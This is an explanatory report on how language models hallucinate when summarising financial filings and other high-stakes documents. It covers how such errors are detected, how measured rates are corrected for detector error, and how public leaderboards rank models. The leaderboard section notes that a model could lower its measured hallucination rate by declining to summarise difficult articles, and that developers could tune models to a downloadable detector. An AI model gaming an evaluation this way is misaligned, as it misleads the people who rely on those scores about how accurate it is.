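# Reducing hallucinations when language models summarise financial and other high-stakes text

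## What counts as a hallucination in a financial summary

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Financial firms use these models to summarise annual reports, earnings releases and other company disclosures, and hospitals and law firms use them to summarise patient records and legal documents. The summaries are fluent, but occasionally one contains a statement that the document does not support, such as a profit figure from the wrong year or a reason for a sales increase that the company never gave. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. When a model has no source document, the term covers any false statement. Li and Liu (2026) write in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* that a misreported revenue figure or an invented growth rate can mislead an investor or put a firm in breach of regulatory requirements.

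### How a model writes a sentence

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes how a language model generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, given all the text before it. This probability is written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). The program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. To get a summary, a user puts an earnings release and an instruction into the prompt, and the model generates the summary as a continuation of that text.

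Suppose the summary so far ends with "Operating margin came to". The release in the prompt, the sentences about margins in the training text, and the words the model has already produced all make some numbers more probable than others. The program then picks a token. It never looks up the margin, divides operating income by revenue, or compares the finished sentence with the release. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, may write down the division first, but it produces those steps in the same way. Because each token becomes context for the next, an error early in a paragraph makes later sentences more likely to agree with it.

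Training alone does not ensure that a summary is faithful to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, noted that developers train most summarisation systems to reproduce human-written summaries word by word, which does not necessarily reward staying close to the source. The human examples can even teach models to add unsupported content. In the collection of BBC articles they studied, journalists had written the example summaries, and 76.9% of a sample of 500 contained something the article did not support. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, write more generally that models absorb statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, similarly argues that if a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure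 in training will lead it to produce some incorrect ones.

### Faithful and correct

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, even if the source is wrong. It is factually correct if its claims are true. Either can hold without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the document says they took place, "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because the document doesn't support it. Conversely, if a company misprints a figure, or restates it a year later, a summary that copied the original figure is faithful but wrong. Comparing the summary with its source can't catch that error, so someone has to check the source itself.

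A summary can be unfaithful to its source in two ways. An intrinsic error conflicts with the source, usually because the model has garbled material from it. An extrinsic error adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues drew this distinction for summaries, and they did not count paraphrase or valid inference as hallucination. That exemption is important in finance because a release supports a growth rate correctly calculated from two of its figures, even if the rate itself doesn't appear in the release.

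Papers define "hallucination" differently, which affects what their published error rates mean. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for output that is inconsistent with a model's training data. By their definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training text is factually wrong but has not hallucinated. Their extrinsic rates therefore do not measure how often a summary adds claims that its source does not support.

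Researchers disagree about how to treat information in a summary that is true but absent from the source. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual, just as a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also acknowledged that such additions could lead to better summaries. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were false. The share is probably lower now, since those systems were far weaker than current ones. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, still count a true addition as extrinsic. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, label it "benign", but even their expert annotators had low agreement on that category.

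For financial summaries, it is safer to count any statement the source doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. Readers assume that everything in a summary of a filing comes from the filing. A detail added from training data can't be checked against the filing, and it may be out of date. For example, a model relying on last year's news may name a chief executive who has since left.

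### An invented earnings release

The following release is fictitious, as is the company.

> Tarnbrook Instruments today reported results for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on March 31, 2026. Revenue was $412.0 million, against $388.7 million in the same quarter of fiscal 2025. The Industrial segment had revenue of $268.0 million and the Medical segment $144.0 million. Operating income was $53.6 million. The order backlog at quarter-end was $96.0 million.

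A fluent but bad summary of it might run:

> Tarnbrook Instruments grew revenue 6% to $412.0 million in the quarter ended June 30, 2026, as demand from hospitals recovered. The Medical segment brought in $268.0 million. Operating margin was 13.8%, and the company ended the quarter with an order backlog of $96.0 billion.

| In the summary | What the release supports | Error | Type | Would a reader notice? |
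|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended June 30 | Quarter ended March 31 | Wrong period | Intrinsic | Only with the company's fiscal calendar in mind |
| Backlog of $96.0 billion | $96.0 million | Wrong unit | Intrinsic | Yes: it is over 200 times the quarter's revenue |
| Medical revenue of $268.0 million | $144.0 million; the larger figure is Industrial | Figure moved to another segment | Intrinsic | Only someone who follows the company |
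| Operating margin of 13.8% | 13.0% | Miscalculation | Intrinsic | No: the summary omits operating income |
| Hospital demand recovered | Nothing | Invented cause | Extrinsic | No |

Only the backlog looks obviously wrong. The 13.8% margin is plausible because it is the right operating income, 53.6, divided by last year's revenue, 388.7. The invented cause and the moved figure make each other more believable, since a reader who sees Medical revenue of $268.0 million has no reason to doubt an explanation involving hospitals.

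A simple search for the summary's numbers in the release would wrongly flag the 6%, which is correct (412.0 divided by 388.7 is 1.06) but not stated in the release. It would also miss the error in the $268.0 million, which appears in the release but belongs to the other segment.

Real models make the same mistakes. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a model that recalled two percentages correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years. Another model credited the company Cadiz with the improved liquidity of a different company, Houston, which hid that Cadiz's cash position had deteriorated. A third model failed to take current assets and current liabilities from a balance sheet, made up the ratios between them, and reported the opposite of the real trend.

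Fluency makes such errors harder to see. Alansari and Luqman note that earlier language models often produced obvious nonsense, which made their hallucinations easier to detect. Li and Liu grade invented financial content by how much effort it takes to detect. A pattern search can find a currency amount such as "USD 1.3 billion", while "growth of 11%" has to be compared with the source. A phrase like "maintained stable debt levels" is the hardest to detect, since it makes a quantitative claim without containing a number. Their scale covers only content with no basis in the source, however, and a check for invented numbers can miss a real figure in the wrong place, like Tarnbrook's $268.0 million.

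### Claims small enough to check

A half-right sentence is hard to judge, so checkers usually break a summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check separately. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a verification system for company use, splits a sentence reporting fourth-quarter revenue of $4.2 billion and net income of $0.8 billion into one claim about revenue and another about net income, each with its own date. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Contradicted and unverifiable claims correspond roughly to intrinsic and extrinsic errors, respectively.

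*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each claim about a figure into four elements: entity, metric, value and date. One claim from the Tarnbrook release would be (Tarnbrook Instruments, Industrial segment revenue, $268.0 million, quarter ended March 31, 2026). If any element is missing, nobody can verify the claim. In the paper's example of an error, the source gave earnings per share of 70.86 yuan for the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai as of March 31, 2025. A small model, Qwen3-8B, got the entity, metric and value right but dated the figure May 15.

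The Tarnbrook summary makes six claims, about revenue, growth, the cause of the growth, Medical revenue, margin and backlog. Five fail if the checker applies the June date only to the revenue figure, since the growth rate then passes, and all six fail if the checker applies it to every claim. The invented cause doesn't fit the four-part form, because "demand from hospitals recovered" has no value to put in the third slot.

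Companies already publish many of their figures in a similar form using XBRL, a machine-readable format in which they tag each figure in a filing with its concept (such as revenue), period and unit. In XBRL International's *Open Information Model 1.0* (2021), a numeric fact consists of a value and its precision, together with a concept and, where they apply, an entity, a period, a unit and further dimensions. A further dimension can be the business unit, as in the Open Risk Manual's *XBRL Axis*, and would distinguish Industrial revenue from Medical revenue. XBRL also distinguishes figures that cover an interval, such as revenue, from those that hold at an instant, such as a backlog. A single date would not be enough to identify a revenue figure, because a quarterly filing may contain both three-month and six-month revenue ending on the same day.

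Often the model receives only excerpts of a filing. Retrieval is the step that finds relevant passages or table cells in a document collection and gives them to the model with the question. Finance relies heavily on retrieval because the answers change. For example, Yin and colleagues note that a model can answer whether a company's profit met expectations only from the latest documents. But if retrieval returns last year's release, the model can summarise it faithfully and still give the user outdated figures. *FinSAgent* (2026), a system that answers questions about SEC filings, lists data from the wrong fiscal period as a separate category of error.

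### Why finance is a hard case

Even a small numerical difference, such as 13.8% in place of 13.0%, is an error in a financial summary. But "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" are the same amount, so a checker has to catch differences in quantity while ignoring differences in format. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converts both numbers to a common scale and rounds them to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. Guo and colleagues recompute derived figures and allow a difference of 0.5% for rounding. Precision can remain a problem after other errors have been reduced. In one of two tests of *FinSAgent*, 15% of the system's remaining errors involved issues such as rounding.

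Date errors were more common than numerical errors in at least one study. Yin and colleagues trained a model to stay faithful to financial documents, then classified its remaining errors. Missing dates made up 55% of them. Another 28% were wrong dates, including relative expressions of time and failed conversions from fiscal to calendar years like the one in the Tarnbrook summary. Numerical errors, mostly imprecise rounding, made up the remaining 17%.

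Many figures in financial prose are also calculated. In a pilot study for *FAITH*, financial experts examined 1,124 pieces of text from the management discussion in nine companies' annual reports and found 300 figures that a reader could recover from the tables and surrounding text. Of these, 212 required only copying a table cell. The other 88, or 29%, required a calculation: 58 compared one metric across periods or categories, 22 combined two metrics, and 8 needed three or more metrics or several steps. Tarnbrook's growth rate is an example of the first kind of calculation, and its margin is an example of the second. In tests by Guo and colleagues, 28.4% of claims involving calculated figures were hallucinated, the highest rate among their six types of claim.

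Checking a calculation is harder than checking a copied figure because the checker has to know which concepts enter the formula, for which period and in which unit, and because companies can define measures such as "adjusted" profit differently. *VeriFin* (2026), another verification system, therefore tests a claim against filing evidence, the arithmetic relationships recorded in XBRL and documented definitions of the metric. It gives no verdict when it cannot establish the necessary support.

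Anyone who wants to rely on machine-written financial summaries therefore needs to know what reduces these errors, how much computing and human time that takes, and which models make the fewest to begin with.

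## How hallucinations are detected and counted

To compare two models, or to find out whether a change to its system has reduced errors, a firm has to count the errors in many summaries. People can check each summary against its source, but they are slow and miss some errors. Most published hallucination rates therefore come from a detector, a program or model that checks whether a source supports a text. Detectors make mistakes too, so these rates depend on the detector as well as on the model that wrote the summaries.

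### Word overlap

The simplest detectors count how many of a summary's words, or short runs of words, also appear in the source. Suppose Tarnbrook's release had said "Revenue grew 6% to $412.0 million in the second quarter", and a summary said "Revenue fell 6% to $412.0 million in the second quarter". Nine of the summary's ten words appear in the source, and so do six of its eight three-word runs. The correct paraphrase "Second-quarter sales were up 6%, at $412.0 million" shares no three-word run with the source, so this method scores the false sentence far above the true one.

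Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured this kind of overlap in 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions about SEC filings. In the median wrong answer, 34% of the three-word runs appeared in the source, against 55% in the median right answer. But a quarter of the right answers scored 15% or less, lower than three quarters of the wrong ones. A cut-off that catches most wrong answers would therefore also reject many loosely worded right ones. In a second set of answers, where many of the wrong ones were small edits of right ones, the averages were close, at 27% for wrong answers and 32% for right ones.

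### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts to judge whether the first supports the second. Its training pairs can include sentences that differ only in a word like "grew" or "fell", so it can learn that the difference matters.

A widely used example is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. HHEM scores a summary against its source from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and its public ranking of language models reports each model's share of such summaries. A flagged summary counts once, whether it has one wrong figure or five. The rate excludes articles that a model declined to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

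The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a leading language model. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, write that the open version's training data included RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people had marked the hallucinations. Vectara keeps the other details of the training confidential.

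Long filings can exceed the maximum input length of many classifiers of this type. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit. One workaround is to cut the source into pieces. An older system called SummaC scores each summary sentence against each source sentence and then combines the scores. This works for copied facts but poorly for calculated ones. If this year's revenue is in one sentence and last year's is in another, neither sentence alone supports the growth rate.

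### A language model as judge

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports the summary. This requires no special training, and the model can write out its reasons, which helps a human reviewer. However, knowledge from the model's earlier training can affect its answer.

In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges by adding short descriptions to correct news summaries. After "Belfast", for instance, they might add "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, or "a city in America", which is false. The judges had to sort 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false one. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.46, against 0.32 for random guessing. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and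 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found.) The judges had difficulty mainly with the true additions.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may do better. But a judge with this weakness may accept a chief executive's name in a summary even though the company's filing never mentions it.

### Comparing several answers

Sampling methods don't need a source at all. A program asks the model the same question several times, on the theory that a model that is guessing will give different answers. It then groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

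SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers give Tarnbrook's operating margin as 13.0% and three give 13.8%, the entropy is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If all ten agree, it is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

Semantic entropy did badly on financial summaries in a test at the bank BNY. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, used 171 examples based on synthetic financial texts, with confusingly similar names and figures close to one another. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, so their entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, which is no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one.

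The grouping may be part of the problem. The program compared answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have almost the same embedding. A graded measure that used the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups reached 0.750 with GPT-5.4, but only 0.468 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Even a better measure wouldn't help with a model that misreads a table the same way every time. Sampling also takes more computation, ten times as much for generation in this test. When the filing is available, checking the summary against it makes more sense.

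### Checking claim by claim

A classifier or judge can assess a whole summary at once, or a program can first split it into atomic claims and check each one, as FinGround and VeriFin do. Checking each claim shows reviewers where the errors are and lets them count wrong claims as well as wrong summaries.

These two counts can look very different for the same model. Suppose that 2% of claims are wrong and that errors are independent of one another. The chance that all the claims in a 20-claim summary are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so 33% of such summaries contain at least one error. In general:

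share of summaries with an error = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

where c is the claim error rate and n is the number of claims. With ten claims the share is 18%, so a model can lower its summary rate just by writing less. To keep 95% of 20-claim summaries free of errors, the model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

Errors in a summary are rarely independent. If a model reads the wrong column of a table, it may get several figures wrong. If 2% of claims are wrong and each summary has 20 claims, the share of summaries with an error could be as low as 2%, if every claim in the bad summaries were wrong, or as high as 40%, if no summary had more than one error. It is therefore better to count both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of summaries with an error than to calculate one from the other.

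The same arithmetic applies to the checker's mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, and one rejected claim is enough to fail a summary, it will fail about a third of good 20-claim summaries. This may be one reason why splitting summaries into claims doesn't always improve accuracy.

### How well detectors agree with people

To test a detector, researchers compare its results with human labels. They often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated texts the detector flags and the share of good texts it passes. A detector that passes everything or guesses at random scores 50%.

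Human labels also contain errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators over two rounds. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each item.

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from difficult cases. They used five detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, to judge summaries by ten language models, and chose articles where the detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, then marked the unsupported passages in 660 summaries. In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for clearly good and clearly bad summaries, on a scale where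 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

No detector in that study had a balanced accuracy above 58%, and the open version of HHEM scored 51%. The researchers had left out most of the easy cases, so these scores don't show that detectors are useless on ordinary summaries. The selection also put HHEM and GPT-4o at a particular disadvantage, because their disagreements with other detectors helped determine which articles were included.

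Tamber and colleagues then tried helping the judge with a method called FaithJudge, which shows a language model other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks and labels, before asking for a verdict on a new summary. In their test on FaithBench, the judge saw nine annotated summaries and assessed the tenth. They scored only the summaries that the annotators considered clearly good or clearly bad. The following table compares balanced accuracy on FaithBench with the average over four test sets, including FaithBench. For the unaided judges, the whole-summary figures are for the better of two prompts.

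| Detector | Four sets, whole summary | Four sets, claim by claim | FaithBench, whole summary | FaithBench, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 67.1% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 77.4% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini, unaided | 76.2% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 67.4% |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | – | – | 79.5% | – |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | – | – | 84.0% | – |

Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM a lot on FaithBench but made the unaided judges slightly worse. The annotated examples made a bigger difference, improving o3-mini, a reasoning model, by 15 percentage points. With the examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%).

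FaithJudge is useful for testing new models on a fixed set of articles, since people have to annotate summaries of those articles only once. It can't help a bank check a summary of a new earnings release, because nobody has annotated other summaries of that release. The bank has to use an unaided detector instead, though probably a stronger one than GPT-4o or o3-mini.

A detector's score also depends on whether the errors in the test were prompted or occurred naturally. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, a benchmark whose creators prompted a model to hallucinate. On two sets of errors that models made naturally, its F1 was 66% to 69%. Prompted errors seem to have a recognisable style, so a detector that finds nearly all of them may still miss many natural ones.

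### Detection in long filings

The articles in FaithBench are mostly between 100 and 400 words long, whereas an annual report often exceeds 100,000 tokens. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests detection in longer financial documents. It uses passages of about 500 tokens from four types of SEC filing: annual reports, current reports, fund summaries and proxy statements. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote right and wrong answers to questions about each passage, and people validated a subset. The researchers then added other text from real filings, up to a total of 30,000 tokens, with the original passage at the beginning, middle or end. The detector has to classify a given answer as right or wrong.

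Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a review on the accounting site Beancount.io, reports results for the short passages. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 0.916, but it had also written the answers. A Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.882, its non-reasoning version scored 0.848, and a model with 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing. All the models got worse as the text grew to 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. The position of the relevant information also affected results, consistent with earlier research in which models made poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. Thrift found no figures for the size of either effect.

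Other evidence on length is mixed. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test on summaries of novels, detectors became less accurate as the text got longer. At 64,000 tokens and above, some models wrote a new summary instead of judging the one they were given. But Chen, Zhu and Wang found no effect of length when they tested a language-model detector on new wrong answers to PHANTOM's questions. It missed 19% to 24% of them whether the text was short or long. Their result covers only missed errors, so the detector could still have wrongly flagged more correct answers in longer texts.

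The type of error made a much bigger difference to that detector. It missed 5% of false statements about regulation, 7% of wrong numbers, 11% of wrong dates and 18% of wrong names, but 26% of unsupported inferences and 38% of reasoning errors. In Tarnbrook's summary, a detector like this would be more likely to catch the wrong backlog than the invented recovery in hospital demand. Chen, Zhu and Wang also tested a revised detector that raised overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but its prompt included the correct answer, which isn't available when checking a new summary.

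A detector may also score well on PHANTOM because of how the wrong answers are written. They average 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0, so a detector could do fairly well by flagging long answers. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. When they gave it the answer without the filing, it kept 80.6% of its advantage over the baseline. Such a detector relies mostly on what wrong answers look like, which will not necessarily help it catch another model's natural errors.

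### Correcting for the detector's errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 50 of them, or 5%, contain a hallucination. A detector catches 90% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. On average, it flags 45 bad summaries and 47.5 good ones, so the measured hallucination rate is 9.25%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false.

If the detector's own error rates are known, it is easy to work backwards. Let p be the true rate, q the reported rate, s the share of bad summaries that the detector catches, and f the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags. Then:

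q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, p = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

When hallucinations are rare, the estimated true rate is very sensitive to f, the share of good summaries that the detector wrongly flags. If f is 4%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 6.1%. If f is 6%, the true rate is 3.9%. Estimating f that precisely takes a lot of human work, because the standard error is still about one percentage point after people have checked 500 good summaries.

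Borrowing s and f from a published test is also risky. On FaithBench's difficult articles, FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of good summaries. If it flagged 8% of summaries of ordinary articles, the formula would give a negative number of hallucinations, which would show that the 13% doesn't apply there. A firm should estimate both numbers from its own documents, using a random sample that includes summaries the detector passed.

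### Which differences between models are real

A comparison of two models is easier than an estimate of either model's true rate. If the detector has the same s and f for both, then:

q₁ − q₂ = (s − f)·(p₁ − p₂)

The false flags cancel out, and the detector only makes the difference look smaller. With the numbers above, a true difference of two points appears as 1.7.

The number of summaries tested limits how small a difference between models can be detected. When reported hallucination rates are around 9%, two models tested on 200 summaries each would have to differ by almost six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With about 7,700 articles, the size of Vectara's current test set, a difference of one point is enough.

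A larger test doesn't help if the detector's error rate differs between models. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 5% of summaries, but the detector wrongly flags 5% of one model's good summaries and 7% of the other's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more freely. The second model will appear 1.9 points worse, and on 7,700 articles that gap will be statistically significant. Tamber and colleagues found uneven errors in practice, with FaithJudge undercounting hallucinations most clearly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen.

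Vectara's HHEM-based ranking of the ten FaithBench models put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in a different order from the human annotators, while FaithJudge's ranking did so for six. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the human ranking came from a small set of difficult articles, but it suggests that models close together in an automatic ranking can easily be in the wrong order.

A ten-point gap between two models' measured hallucination rates on several thousand shared articles is probably real, even with an imperfect detector, but a gap of one or two points is not good evidence that one model is more faithful than the other. To settle a difference that small, a firm would need people to check a random sample of both models' summaries without knowing which model wrote each one.

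## Which models stay closest to a supplied text

Several public rankings compare how faithfully language models write from a text in the prompt, but they order the models differently. In Vectara's ranking, some small models have among the lowest hallucination rates, and several of the most capable models do badly. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, large models mostly beat smaller ones from the same developer. Google's Gemini 2.5 models do well in both rankings and in a third that uses FaithJudge.

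### Vectara's ranking

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) originally asked each model for concise summaries of 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and compared the models on the 831 documents that all of them summarised. In the April 2025 edition, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.7% of summaries, and OpenAI's o3-mini had 0.8%. By August, Vectara had added Finix-S1-32B, from the Chinese company Ant Group, at 0.6%. Those rates correspond to about six, seven and five summaries with hallucinations, respectively, so the order at the top meant very little.

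Vectara cited this crowding when it replaced the test in November 2025. The new test has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara keeps them private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The articles cover business, education, finance, law, medicine, politics, science, sports, stocks and technology. Vectara classes about half of them as complex, giving a passage from a chip's reference manual as an example of a complex text and a first-person account of panic attacks as a simple one.

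The prompt is also stricter than before. It tells the model to use only the information in the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original's length. A model that can't summarise an article is supposed to reply with a fixed sentence, and Vectara then leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate.

Hallucination rates were much higher on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate at launch, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Several reasoning models exceeded 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Across models, rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with article length.

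Vectara's launch chart of the 25 best models left out any that summarised fewer than 95% of the articles. That limits how much a model can gain by refusing but doesn't remove the advantage. In the extreme case, a model that would have got 8 in every 100 articles wrong could decline 5 of those 8 and have an error rate of 3.2% on the articles it did summarise.

In Vectara's March 2026 ranking, Ant Group's finix_s1_32b had a hallucination rate of 1.8%, against 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Given the number of articles tested, chance could easily explain the gap between the last two, but not Finix's lead over them. Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out later, so that edition doesn't cover the leading models of autumn 2026. AA-Omniscience covers some newer models, but it tests whether they guess at facts from memory, not whether they stay close to a supplied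 text.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to its detector, HHEM, and to a program that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the new test ends by offering both. High error rates help to sell these products, but that gives Vectara no obvious reason to favour one developer over another. A more direct conflict arose in April 2025, when Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fourth with an error rate of 0.9%, as measured by Vectara's detector.

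Developers could also tune their models to the detector. Anyone can download the open version of HHEM and train a model to score well on it. Nothing suggests that Ant Group did this, but a very low rate from HHEM would be more convincing if a different detector confirmed it.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's benchmark covers a wider range of tasks, including summarising, answering questions and rewriting. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each containing a document and a human-written request. The documents run to 32,000 tokens, like Vectara's, but average 2,500. According to Google DeepMind (2024), 29.0% of the examples are medical and 22.3% are legal, and finance is among the other subjects. The designers removed requests that needed mathematics or complex reasoning, so the benchmark barely tests calculated figures such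 as growth rates and margins.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each response. A response counted as accurate only if the document supported every claim that needed support. The judges also checked whether each response met the user's request, because a model can avoid errors by saying almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This reply is faithful to the report but useless, so it scores the same as a hallucination.

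Jacovi and colleagues used several models as judges because models tend to favour their own output. They tested the judges on about 400 responses that people had labelled. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. They rejected 17%, 11% and 5% of the grounded ones, respectively. With such errors, a true difference of ten points between two models would show up as only about four. Gemini 2.0 Flash led an early edition with 83.6%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

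Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced a second version of the benchmark in December. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, holds the private questions and runs the tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version's judges as significantly improved and reports results for 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2% of its responses judged accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were too close to rank. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 45.6%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lowest, at 36.2% and 29.3%.

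Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give a hallucination rate comparable to Vectara's. The 25.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses that failed include some that did not meet the request, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a long answer.

### FaithJudge and the Hong Kong report

Vectara also publishes a smaller ranking based on FaithJudge, the method that shows a judge human-annotated examples for the same source. Tamber and colleagues explain that it covers summarisation, question answering and writing prose from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 6.26% of responses, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65% and a revised version of DeepSeek-R1 at 9.78%. GPT-4.1 had 11.94%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.05% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.74%. All 12 rates correspond to whole numbers of errors out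 of 511, which suggests that the two Gemini models differ by two responses.

The following table lists these results for models that appear in more than one ranking. A dash means this comparison has no figure for that model, though the ranking itself may include one. Lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

| Model | Vectara, old set | Vectara, new set at launch | FaithJudge | FACTS Grounding, second version |
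|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% (preview) | – | 6.65% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% (preview) | – | 6.26% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% | – | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | – | over 10% | – | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | over 10% | – | 61.8% (with reasoning) |
| Grok 4 | – | over 10% | – | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | – | 11.94% | 45.6% |
| o3 | 6.8% | – | – | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.6% | – | – | 29.3% |
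| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | over 10% | 9.78% (revised version) | – |

Google's models take three of the top four places in Google's own benchmark. This probably reflects real faithfulness rather than bias in the judges, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro also lead the FaithJudge ranking and both did well on Vectara's old set. The evidence against o3 and o4-mini is also consistent, since both did worse than GPT-4.1 with two different methods.

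GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are harder to rank because they are near the top of FACTS Grounding, but their hallucination rates on Vectara's new set are at least three times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The University of Hong Kong Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* covers 37 Chinese and American models, tested in Chinese. GPT-5 took the top two places, in its thinking and automatic settings, and the Claude 4 Opus models came close behind. The school's summary, *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, describes DeepSeek's models as relatively weak.

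This ranking is less useful for choosing a model to summarise filings, because the overall score combines faithfulness to the prompt with factual correctness from memory. In the part of the table published by the University of Hong Kong, Spark 4.0 Ultra ranked last because it scored 19 for factual correctness, despite scoring 64 for faithfulness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked one place higher with a faithfulness score of 56.

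### Why small models can come out ahead

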